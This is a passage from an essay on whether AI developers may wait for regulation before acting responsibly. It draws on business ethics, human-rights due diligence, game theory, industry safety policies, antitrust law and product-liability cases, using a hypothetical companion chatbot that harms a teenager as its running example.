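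Ideally, regulation would stop firms from exploiting market failures. But Heath calls the law "a blunt instrument", and some bad practices are almost impossible to write rules against. One of his examples is advertising food as "now fat free" when it never contained any fat. Other practices remain legal "simply because legislators have not yet gotten around to prohibiting" them. Heath's view directly contradicts the permission argument, because if a practice is wrong for exploiting a market failure, it was wrong before the legislature noticed it.

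Heath compares business to sport. Competitors may treat each other on the field in ways that would be unkind elsewhere, but good sportsmanship rules out exploiting a loophole that the organisers overlooked or could not close. For example, some athletes without asthma take asthma drugs to perform better, and officials cannot easily ban the drugs because other athletes need them. Heath thinks athletes who take the drugs without needing them still violate the spirit of the rules.

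Heath also thinks companies should not oppose new rules that would correct a market failure. The petroleum industry fought the ban on leaded gasoline. Heath calls this "doubly unethical" because the companies first profited from a market failure and then paid to preserve it. By the same reasoning, if Bores is right that OpenAI worked to defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, the company can hardly cite the absence of an audit requirement as a defence.

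The chatbot company is exploiting two market failures. It knows from its tests what long conversations can do to an unhappy user, but the teenager and the parents don't. When a teenager is harmed, the family and the health service bear most of the cost, so the subscription price is too low. On Heath's view, the company must stop profiting from these failures. It could check ages, make the product safe for younger users, or keep it off the market until it does one of these.

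Heath's theory oddly makes harm to a child sound like a pricing error, when most people would think the company had wronged the child even if the market worked well in every other respect. But this is a reason to think that Heath asks too little of companies, so it does not help the company.

Another problem is motivation. A reviewer of Heath's later book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, asked why a company would care more about the efficiency of the market than about making extra profit within the law. Heath concedes that competitive pressure would probably prevent any corporation from following all his rules in the near term, and that it may sometimes excuse a company that breaks them. Those are good reasons to pass laws, but they do not show that a company acts well by taking advantage of their absence.

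### Do companies have the knowledge and the standing?

The main objection to Heath is a more careful version of the authority argument. He wants companies not to profit in ways that ideal regulation would prevent, but nobody can look up what ideal regulation requires. Should the minimum age for a companion chatbot be 13, 16 or 18? Should the company demand identity documents, which puts adults' privacy at risk, or guess users' ages from their behaviour, which will lock out some adults by mistake? Perhaps the chatbot comforts more lonely teenagers than it harms. Managers would have to guess, and they have a financial interest in getting the answers wrong.

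According to the economic theory of the second best, once a market violates one of the ideal conditions, moving closer to the others does not necessarily improve the result. Heath uses this finding against people who assume that more competition always helps. It also means that managers can't be certain they will do good by correcting one failure in a market that has several.

Even managers who knew the right rule would have no democratic mandate to impose it, however public-spirited they were.

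On knowledge, Heath answers that managers are usually best placed to tell whether a profit comes from lowering costs or from shifting them onto somebody else. The chatbot company has test results and conversation logs that legislators lack. The company can recognise that it is profiting from what parents don't know without first working out the perfect national policy on age checks.

Heath lets managers pursue profit, provided their methods are consistent with the purpose of the market. He does not ask them to choose society's goals. According to the reviewer of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, they should instead take guidance from the policy objectives behind existing regulation. This partly answers Friedman's worry about executives spending other people's money on causes of their own choosing, since declining to profit from a child's confusion is not much like levying a tax.

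These answers work well when nearly everyone agrees that the conduct is harmful. Few legislators, if any, would want chatbots to teach children to keep secrets from their parents. The answers work much less well for the choice between curing diseases sooner and reducing the risk of a catastrophe, because people disagree deeply about how to weigh the two. The authority argument has force in that case, but a developer that relies on it should publish what it knows, avoid steps that legislators could not reverse, and keep its lobbyists from obstructing legislators.

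In *Everyone's Business*, Abraham Singer and Amit Ron draw a stronger conclusion from the same worry. According to ECGI's *Business ethics is inherently political*, they argue that business leaders, like mayors, hold social offices, and that these offices carry democratic obligations that neither private conscience nor loyalty to shareholders can fully satisfy. If they are right, lacking a mandate gives an executive more reason to answer to the people a product affects.

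### A responsibility independent of the state

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in June 2011. The principles give states a duty to protect people against abuses by companies, and give companies a separate responsibility to respect human rights. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm to those rights that they are involved in.

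According to the official commentary on Principle 11, a company's responsibility exists "independently of States' abilities and/or willingness" to meet their own obligations, and "over and above compliance with national laws and regulations". If a government fails to protect teenagers from dangerous chatbots, it has failed in its own duty, but the chatbot company's responsibility is unchanged. A company also cannot offset the harm with good works, so a developer whose models help to cure diseases still has to avoid injuring the people who use its chatbot.

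To meet this responsibility, companies should carry out "human rights due diligence", an ongoing process of looking for harm, acting on what they find, checking whether the action worked and reporting it to outsiders. They should start as early as possible and reassess before major decisions such as a product launch. They must also consider risks to people, not just to the company, so a legal memo estimating the cost of future lawsuits would not be enough. How much a company should do depends partly on how severe the harm could be, including how many people it could affect and whether it could be remedied.

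For the companion chatbot, due diligence would involve roughly the following:

- Before release, the company would find out who is likely to use the product in practice, whatever age its terms of use specify. It would test long conversations with simulated young users in distress, and consult teenagers, parents and independent specialists in child health.
- It would give somebody the authority and the budget to change the product or delay the launch if the tests went badly.
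- After release, it would monitor complaints and signs of dependence, and test again whenever it replaced the underlying model, since a new model may behave differently.
- It would publish enough for outsiders to judge whether the precautions were adequate, and help to put things right for people it had harmed.

If the company built its chatbot on another developer's model, that developer would have responsibilities too. If it contributed to the harm, it should stop contributing and use its influence to reduce any remaining harm. Even if it did not contribute, it should try to prevent harm directly linked to its product. For example, it could require customers to run age checks and cut off their access to the model if they refuse.

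Khandhadai (2025), in *Why regulation is essential to tame tech's rush for AI*, applies the same approach to AI companies. She compares them to car manufacturers, which have to assess a vehicle's dangers while developing it, and includes young people's mental health among the risks AI companies should examine. Like Heath, she thinks the companies that design and sell a technology are best placed to anticipate its dangers. But she wants the law to require due diligence, partly so that responsible companies are not the only ones paying for it.

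Her proposal points to the main weakness of the Guiding Principles, which is that they are not binding law. The United Nations specified that they create no new obligations under international law, and that the responsibility to respect human rights is distinct from legal liability. A family could not sue the chatbot company merely for ignoring them, and a company cannot assume that due diligence will protect it from a lawsuit. Still, even without a statute, a developer cannot easily claim that nobody had told it what to do.

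### Can anyone blame a company?

All this assumes that a company can have moral duties, which Friedman doubted. "Only people can have responsibilities", he wrote, though he allowed that a corporation might in some sense have "artificial responsibilities". If he was right, blaming a developer means only blaming certain people who work there, and when none of them did anything very bad, there may be no one to blame.

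The philosopher Peter French argued the opposite in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). Every corporation has a decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's own. When employees act through that structure, the corporation acts, and it can have reasons that none of them share. For example, an engineer may switch on a chatbot only to keep her job, while the company releases it to gain users.

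In *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), Philip Pettit gave three conditions for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge the options, and have enough control to act on that judgement. He argued that organised groups can meet all three, and used a voting puzzle to show that a group's judgement can differ from the sum of its members' judgements. Suppose three directors of the chatbot company each support age checks only if the danger is serious, the checks would work and the cost is bearable.

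| | Is the danger serious? | Would checks work? | Is the cost bearable? | Add age checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The board accepts every reason for age checks by two votes to one, and then unanimously rejects age checks. To be consistent, it would have to adopt a policy that no director supports, or revise one of the majority's answers. A company that wants to act coherently over time therefore cannot form its judgements by simply copying its members' opinions. Pettit also warned that if people never hold groups responsible, individuals can organise to do harm together without any of them being fully to blame.

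It can make sense to blame a company, though some people find it strange to blame something that cannot feel guilty. Besides wanting a wrongdoer to feel guilty, people want it to admit what happened, repair the damage and behave differently, and a company can do all three.

Blaming the company does not excuse the people inside it, though it can be hard to work out who did what. Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to a government decision that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge individuals by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted otherwise, rather than blame only whoever was at the top or everyone as a group.

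Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, killing some of them, because of faulty software and poor safety practices. She criticised the habit of blaming the computer, treating bugs as inevitable, and claiming ownership of software while refusing liability for it. She recommended clearer standards of care and strict liability, so that producers would have a reason to prevent harm even when nobody could trace it to one careless person.

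At the chatbot company, a researcher ran the tests, a product manager read the results and an executive set the launch date. If the researcher reported the danger clearly and had no say over the release, she may have done all that anyone could reasonably ask. An executive who read her report and launched anyway is much more to blame. Outsiders can judge how much blame each deserves only if the company recorded who knew what and who approved the release. A company that keeps no such records has created its own problem of many hands and should not benefit from it.

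### Systems that nobody can predict

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its training and experience as well as its design, so its makers and operators may be unable to predict it even in principle. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can justly be blamed for some of the harm the machines cause.

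This argument seems to fit modern chatbots very well. No programmer wrote the sentence that encouraged the teenager to hide her troubles, and no one at the company could have predicted it.

A company that could not predict what its system would say still chose to release it, and it did not need to foresee the exact sentence to expect harm. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong and users hold five million conversations a day, the company should expect about five bad ones daily, even though it cannot know which they will be. Insurers and drug companies routinely make decisions about this sort of risk.

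Alexandra Frye developed a similar reply in *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (Blog of the APA, 2025). She drew on the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance (what people know they don't know) and opaque ignorance (what they have not yet imagined). Developers already know that models make things up, struggle in situations unlike their training data and cannot reliably explain their own outputs. They can test for the resulting problems, monitor them and plan a response. Frye thinks a company deserves milder blame for harm it could not have foreseen, but it still has to fix the problem quickly, be open about it and compensate people fairly.

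This reply shows that a developer can't excuse itself just by proving that a particular output surprised everyone. It still has to defend its decision to release the system, given how much it knew it couldn't predict, how bad the results might be and what precautions it took. Some risks are worth taking, and nobody can predict every effect of a new drug either, so the reply doesn't show that releasing an unpredictable system is always wrong.

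There may still be a gap in responsibility for kinds of harm that no reasonable person would have thought to look for. That gap should shrink as developers learn from incidents, and it does not excuse the chatbot company, whose own tests had revealed the danger.

### Blaming the user

The company can still make a small-scale version of the notice argument by pointing out that the teenager lied about her age and ignored its reminders that the chatbot was not a real person. It might add that her parents should have supervised her.

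Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, gave several examples of companies shifting responsibility. The companion service Character.AI reminded users that its characters were not real people, and its rival Replika warned them that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". The researchers did not think such warnings were necessarily unwise, but they asked why apps misleading enough to need them were freely available to teenagers. They also noted that Replika had not yet introduced an effective way to check users' ages.

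They also argued that blaming individuals distracts from laws and product design. Their evidence comes mainly from debates about climate change, so it is only suggestive about AI, but the moral point does not depend on it.

Maitra and colleagues accept that users bear some responsibility. Courts have rightly penalised lawyers who cited cases that an AI had invented, for instance. But a lawyer has a professional duty to check citations and knows how. A warning can shift responsibility only to someone who can understand it and act on it. A lonely 15-year-old is much less able to, especially when the company has designed the chatbot to feel like a friend and so to make her forget the warning. Her parents may be partly at fault, but they have not seen the company's test results, and their fault does not excuse the company.

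The argument from user responsibility is much stronger when the user is an adult. Altman told the Senate in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool". Many adults would resent a company that treated them like children, and an adult who deliberately bypasses a chatbot's safeguards deserves much of the blame for what follows. But a company that relies on this defence has a reason to find out which of its users are adults, even if no law requires it to.

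## Does competition excuse a developer that waits for rules?

Suppose the chatbot company admits that it should check its users' ages and promises to start once every company has to. It says that if it starts now, teenagers will move to a rival that doesn't check, and it will lose customers without protecting anyone. Heath allowed that competitive pressure may sometimes excuse a company. Developers of the most advanced models also cite competitive pressure when they discuss much larger dangers, and they often add that developers in other countries would continue even if every American company stopped.

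The AI employees who asked Washington for help in July 2026 relied on the same reasoning. Their statement had more than 1,200 signatures by the end of that month, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The Decoder noted that the statement did not call for a pause. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

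### Why each company is tempted to ship

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this problem with a term from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side makes the choice that is best for itself, and both end up worse off. The table gives invented payoffs for companies A and B, with A's first. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B ships fast |
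|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A ships fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by shipping and 3 by waiting. If B ships, A gets 1 by shipping and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by shipping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both ship and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited.

A law could change this. A company gains 1 by shipping whatever its rival does, so a penalty greater than 1 would make holding back the better choice. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for a law against selling a product while continuing to sell it.

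But the table includes only the companies' interests and leaves out the people their products might injure. It explains why a company is tempted to ship, but doesn't show that shipping is right. A factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river faces the same payoffs, and they don't justify the dumping.

The payoffs may also be wrong for the most serious risks. An executive who believes a race could kill everyone has little reason to want to race alone. Suppose shipping while B holds back is worth only 2 to A, instead of 4. A now does best by holding back if B does, and ships only if it expects B to ship. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Companies in this position mainly need a reliable way to check on each other, which they could set up before any legislature acts.

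### What one company's restraint achieves

Withholding a harmful product may do some good even when every rival is tempted to release one. Suppose a product would cause 100 deaths, and a rival would release an equivalent with probability 0.8 if the developer withheld it. Withholding it would reduce the expected deaths from 100 to 80.

A developer might reply that its version is safer than a rival's, doing, for example, 60 units of harm instead of 100. Whether releasing it reduces total harm depends on how likely the rival is to release its product, and on whether the safer product replaces the rival's or sells alongside it.

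| What the developer does | Expected harm if the rival's probability is 0.5 | Expected harm if it is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds its product | 50 | 80 |
| Ships, and fully replaces the rival's product | 60 | 60 |
| Ships, and adds to the rival's product | 110 | 140 |

If one product fully replaces the other, shipping lowers expected harm only when the probability is above 0.6. If the two products' harms add up, shipping always raises expected harm.

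Most real cases probably fall in between. If the safer product displaces a share *d* of the rival's harm, and the rival ships with probability *p*, shipping lowers expected harm only when *p* × *d* is greater than 0.6. The developer would have to displace more than 75 per cent of the harm if *p* is 0.8, and more than 60 per cent even if the rival were certain to ship. A developer that makes this argument needs evidence that it is taking customers from a more dangerous product, not just bringing new customers into the market. It could also lower total harm by persuading rivals to improve, as Amodei's "Race to the Top" supposes.

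Delaying a release can also prevent harm, even when a rival is certain to release an equivalent product. If the product does 10 units of harm a month and the rival's would come out four months later, waiting those four months averts 40 units. Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A few months can be enough to fix a known fault.

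A company's own estimate of how likely its rivals are to release a similar product deserves some suspicion, because a higher estimate gives the company more freedom to sell. The company also influences what its rivals do, since a successful release shows them that customers want the product. If five developers each release something because they are sure the other four will, all five predictions come true, but only because the developers acted on them.

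The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples was a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons on the grounds that someone equally qualified would otherwise take it. In another, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's bowl. On the next, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover thought a tiny harm should count as a fraction of the total and not as zero, so the bandits are as much to blame for the second raid as for the first.

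Developers in a race often resemble the bandits more than the scientist. One company's release may bring dangerous capabilities forward by only a few weeks, but many releases together can bring them forward by years.

If a rival would do the same harm at the same time, as in the scientist's case, a developer's refusal doesn't help the victims. But the developer that actually harms them still owes them an explanation and a remedy, just as a burglar is still guilty if another burglar would have robbed the same house.

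Foreign competition makes the excuse stronger for some dangers. OpenAI wrote in late 2026 that models from around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach today's frontier. If so, one company can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but probably can't prevent it. But foreign competition doesn't excuse an American company whose chatbot encourages an American teenager to keep secrets from her parents.

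The competition argument is also hard to reconcile with a request for national rules. A national law can cover every product sold in the country, including foreign ones, as the EU's does, but it can't stop a foreign developer from building a dangerous system at home. If a company thinks its own restraint is useless for that reason, a law binding only American companies wouldn't solve the problem either, and the company should be pressing for an international agreement. Anthropic did so in June, when it became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios.

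### Competitor clauses in safety policies

OpenAI included a version of this argument in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for severe risks and setting safeguards. Under the April 2025 revision, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

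OpenAI reasoned that a safeguard may achieve less once the same danger is available elsewhere. The clause is narrower than the usual excuse because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous product. But OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has grown, and a second dangerous product can easily add to the risk from the first.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the clause was a sign of a race to the bottom, with competitive pressure governing OpenAI's decisions. The promise to stay more protective than the rival only partly addresses his concern, because a company that is always slightly more careful than the least careful developer can still lower its standards a long way.

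Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises regular public reports on risk, but it commits to delaying development only in narrower circumstances, essentially when it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

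Kaplan argued that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone. The company also argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, welcomed the emphasis on openness but saw the change as a sign that safety methods were not keeping up with the models. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger might rise too gradually to cause alarm.

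Asking the leading developer to stop first makes some sense. If no rival is close behind, somebody else is unlikely to ship an equivalent soon, so a delay averts more harm. But if every developer would stop only when it was in the lead, the companies in second and third place would never have to stop, and the leader could avoid stopping by deciding that it was no longer in front.

Since then, both companies have slowed down without waiting for the others. In mid-September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no executive who called for restraint had said which model would arrive later as a result. According to Lotz, Amodei had disclosed by the end of November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said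 no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors.

These decisions weaken the claim that competition prevents a company from acting alone. Anthropic could reply that it never said it would refuse to slow down, only that it would not bind itself in advance. This difference matters because a rival can plan around a public promise but not around a delay it hears about later. But the public can't rely on the company to delay again if it is free not to.

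### The proposals for shared limits

In November, OpenAI proposed limits that would apply to every leading developer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each fragment of a text, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. Its loss is the average of −log(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the fragment that followed, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better for both. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

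According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7), and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1). Pachocki, the chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to pass a given level until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough. He published OpenAI's figures even though they would show competitors more clearly where it stood, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

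Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, loosen the limits as safety methods improve, and require proof of adequate safeguards at each step. They argued that cautious companies would be left behind without shared rules. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wrote that OpenAI's September pause in training had come "at a real competitive cost".

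They also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Taken literally, this commitment does not depend on what rivals do. A company that made it sincerely could not later justify building such a system by arguing that somebody else was about to.

Constantin noted that the proposal left open where the first limit would be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without answers, the proposal doesn't solve the dilemma, because in either version of the game, a company that cannot tell whether its rival is holding back has a reason to ship.

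On December 4, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He also described problems with using loss as a limit. Each company measures it on its own private code, so nobody can compare the results directly. Loss also reflects only pretraining and misses reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs. The Rupture Brief noted from Kaplan's figures that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Under a limit based on loss, the two would have counted as equals. Kaplan warned that companies facing such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

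In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much such a limit would achieve. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, capabilities rose about 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-model frontier (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading private models behaved similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure whether they would, especially once a cap had pushed developers to look for other improvements. Halving the speed of progress would be a large effect, but far from stopping it.

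The Rupture Brief reported that Kaplan suggested adding outside evaluators who work inside the companies. This addresses the assurance problem more directly than a better measure would, because a company could slow down knowing that someone was checking its rivals.

Microsoft joined the calls for rules on December 8. In *AI safety can't wait*, its president, Brad Smith (2026), wrote that technology was moving faster than society's ability to keep the public safe. He added that nobody inside the industry "controls or feels fully accountable to address" the system it has built, according to *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026). Smith said the race was "being run without rules" and asked for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and government evaluation of advanced models. He also wanted cloud companies to be required to know which customers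 are using AI models, better preparation for incidents, and more international cooperation.

Smith's description of the industry fairly matches the payoff table, but that doesn't mean nobody is accountable. Each company still controls its own products, and Microsoft controls more than most, as a major investor in OpenAI and the owner of one of the largest cloud services. It could check its own cloud customers without waiting for Congress. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, accused the company of double standards and thought its request looked like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". The charge of double standards is strongest for proposals Microsoft could follow cheaply, because the company can more reasonably say it is waiting for others when acting alone would be expensive.

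### What antitrust law prevents

Companies that agree to slow down together risk violating antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like a restraint of trade, even if their motives are good.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, six days after Amodei published his call to pace the frontier. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages and an order to stop (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would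 need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Lehane then confirmed that the three companies had already been working together for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

Developers that agree with each other to slow down may violate antitrust law even if their motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that companies may not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The developers could distinguish their case by showing that they had agreed only on safety standards, or that each had decided separately to slow down.

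The companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration responded critically, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His personal opinion was that they were asking for barriers to protect them from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

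Specialists mostly think an antitrust exemption is unnecessary. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about one, most of those who replied opposed it but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes several who favoured "business review letters", in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

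Antitrust law is therefore a reasonable excuse for not signing a private agreement to limit progress, at least until the agencies give clearer guidance, but it does not excuse much else. The Sherman Act does not stop a company from delaying its own model, and American courts generally protect companies that jointly petition the government for legislation, even legislation that would reduce competition. If Congress imposed a limit on all developers, they would not need to agree on one among themselves.

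### Are developers helping to bring about common rules?

The competition argument depends on a company's willingness to accept rules that bind everyone. A company that says it would hold back if its competitors had to is claiming to prefer mutual restraint to a race. If it then works to defeat such rules, either it does not have that preference or it is unwilling to make the sacrifices restraint requires, and it is partly responsible for the lack of rules. It may still oppose a badly written bill, but it should then support a workable alternative that would bind it, not just regulation in general.

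Leading developers have supported each other's calls for rules. When Hassabis published a proposal for regulation in July 2026, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly praised it, VandeHei reported. Lobbying spending is harder to interpret, because companies must disclose the subjects they lobbied on but not the side they took. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million in 2025 and that OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, but Meta's total covers many issues besides AI.

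Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours light regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million that year, according to Federal Election Commission filings. The other main donor was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The group's first target, chosen in November 2025, was Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta created its own political groups to support state candidates who shared its views on AI.

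Brockman gave the money personally, so it is not strictly OpenAI's. But he is the company's president, and Fortune (2026) reported that Lehane, who speaks for OpenAI on policy, was considered a force behind the committee. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fortune in April that OpenAI's latest policy paper was "a real improvement from previous documents". He liked some of its ideas on auditing and incident reporting but also pointed to the committee's lobbying.

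In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to free developers from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. By September 2026, it was asking Congress for mandatory rules. The events of that summer gave it good reason to change its position. But its efforts against audit requirements, as Bores described them, make it hard for the company to blame its conduct on the lack of common rules. Its case would be stronger if its executives stopped funding campaigns against legislators who write such rules.

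Anthropic comes closer to meeting the condition. It endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature passed it. It also donated $20 million to Public First Action, which supports the other side of the same political fight. Lotz reported that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. The company has at least spent money on getting the rules it says it needs, though this does not prove that every rule it supports is a good one.

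Meta has the weakest claim to the excuse. In 2025, it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta may sincerely believe that European rules go too far, but then it can't also say that it is only waiting for rules.

### When large companies shape the rules

Ferguson and Endicott point out a problem with this test: a company can also support regulation for selfish reasons. Sacks raised the same worry in September when he spoke of regulatory capture. A large developer can afford lawyers, auditors and months of testing that a small one cannot, so an expensive licensing system might protect the large developer from competition.

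The worry is more serious for some rules than for others. The heaviest duties in California and New York apply only to the largest developers, so those laws do little to keep out start-ups. A licence for every advanced model, as in the MONITOR Act, could be a bigger obstacle, depending on its cost and on who needs one. A limit on capabilities would probably hurt the leaders most, since they would reach it first while smaller rivals caught up.

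Incumbents can also benefit from weak rules. They might persuade Congress to require only what they already do, or to override stricter state laws in return for modest federal duties. A company could then cite its compliance as proof that it had behaved responsibly. This kind of capture is harder to notice than a barrier to entry, because the company appears to be accepting regulation.

Legislators can reduce both dangers by exempting small developers from the most expensive duties, paying for independent expertise, and letting states add to federal requirements. They should also be wary of treating a company's support as evidence against a bill. If they rejected every rule that a large developer favoured, companies could block regulation by endorsing it, and the race would continue.

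## Can developers be held liable where no AI law applies?

An injured person can sue a developer even if legislators have not passed any AI rules. American judges made most of tort law one case at a time, and they have often held companies responsible for conduct that no regulator had forbidden.

### Cars, tugboats and asbestos

Congress did not authorise federal safety standards for cars until 1966. Half a century earlier, Donald MacPherson was thrown out of his Buick when a wheel made of defective wood collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier. It had sold the car to a dealer, so it had no contract with MacPherson. Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to its direct customer, unless the product was something like poison or explosives.

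New York's highest court disagreed. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) held for the majority that a manufacturer must take care if its product would probably endanger people when badly made, and if it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it. The law imposed this duty regardless of any contract. The dissenting judge objected that the wheel supplier was reputable and that none of the 80,000 wheels it had delivered had previously proved defective. Cardozo thought Buick should have tested the wheels anyway, because it was responsible for the finished car. He left open whether the makers of parts owed the same duty. Later courts generally decided that they did, which matters to a developer whose model other companies build into their products.

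Following an industry's customs is not a complete defence either. In 1928, a storm off New Jersey sank two coal barges under tow. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. No law required tugs to carry receivers, and most owners did not supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that radios were cheap compared with what they could save, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

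*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to show that American courts judge companies by reasonable practice, not just common practice. A developer that tests its models as much as its rivals do may still be careless if the whole industry tests too little. But negligence was easier to prove in that case than it will be in most AI cases, because radios were proven devices that some tugs already carried, and few safeguards for AI models are as well tested.

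Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969 and developed two diseases that asbestos causes. Selling the insulation was legal throughout. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturers for failing to warn him. It held that a manufacturer must know its product as an expert would, keep up with research, and test for dangers. None of the defendants had tested how their insulation affected the people who installed it. A company therefore can't avoid liability by failing to investigate its product's dangers. The case also shows that compensation can come too late for the injured person, since Borel died before the trial.

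### How a negligence claim works

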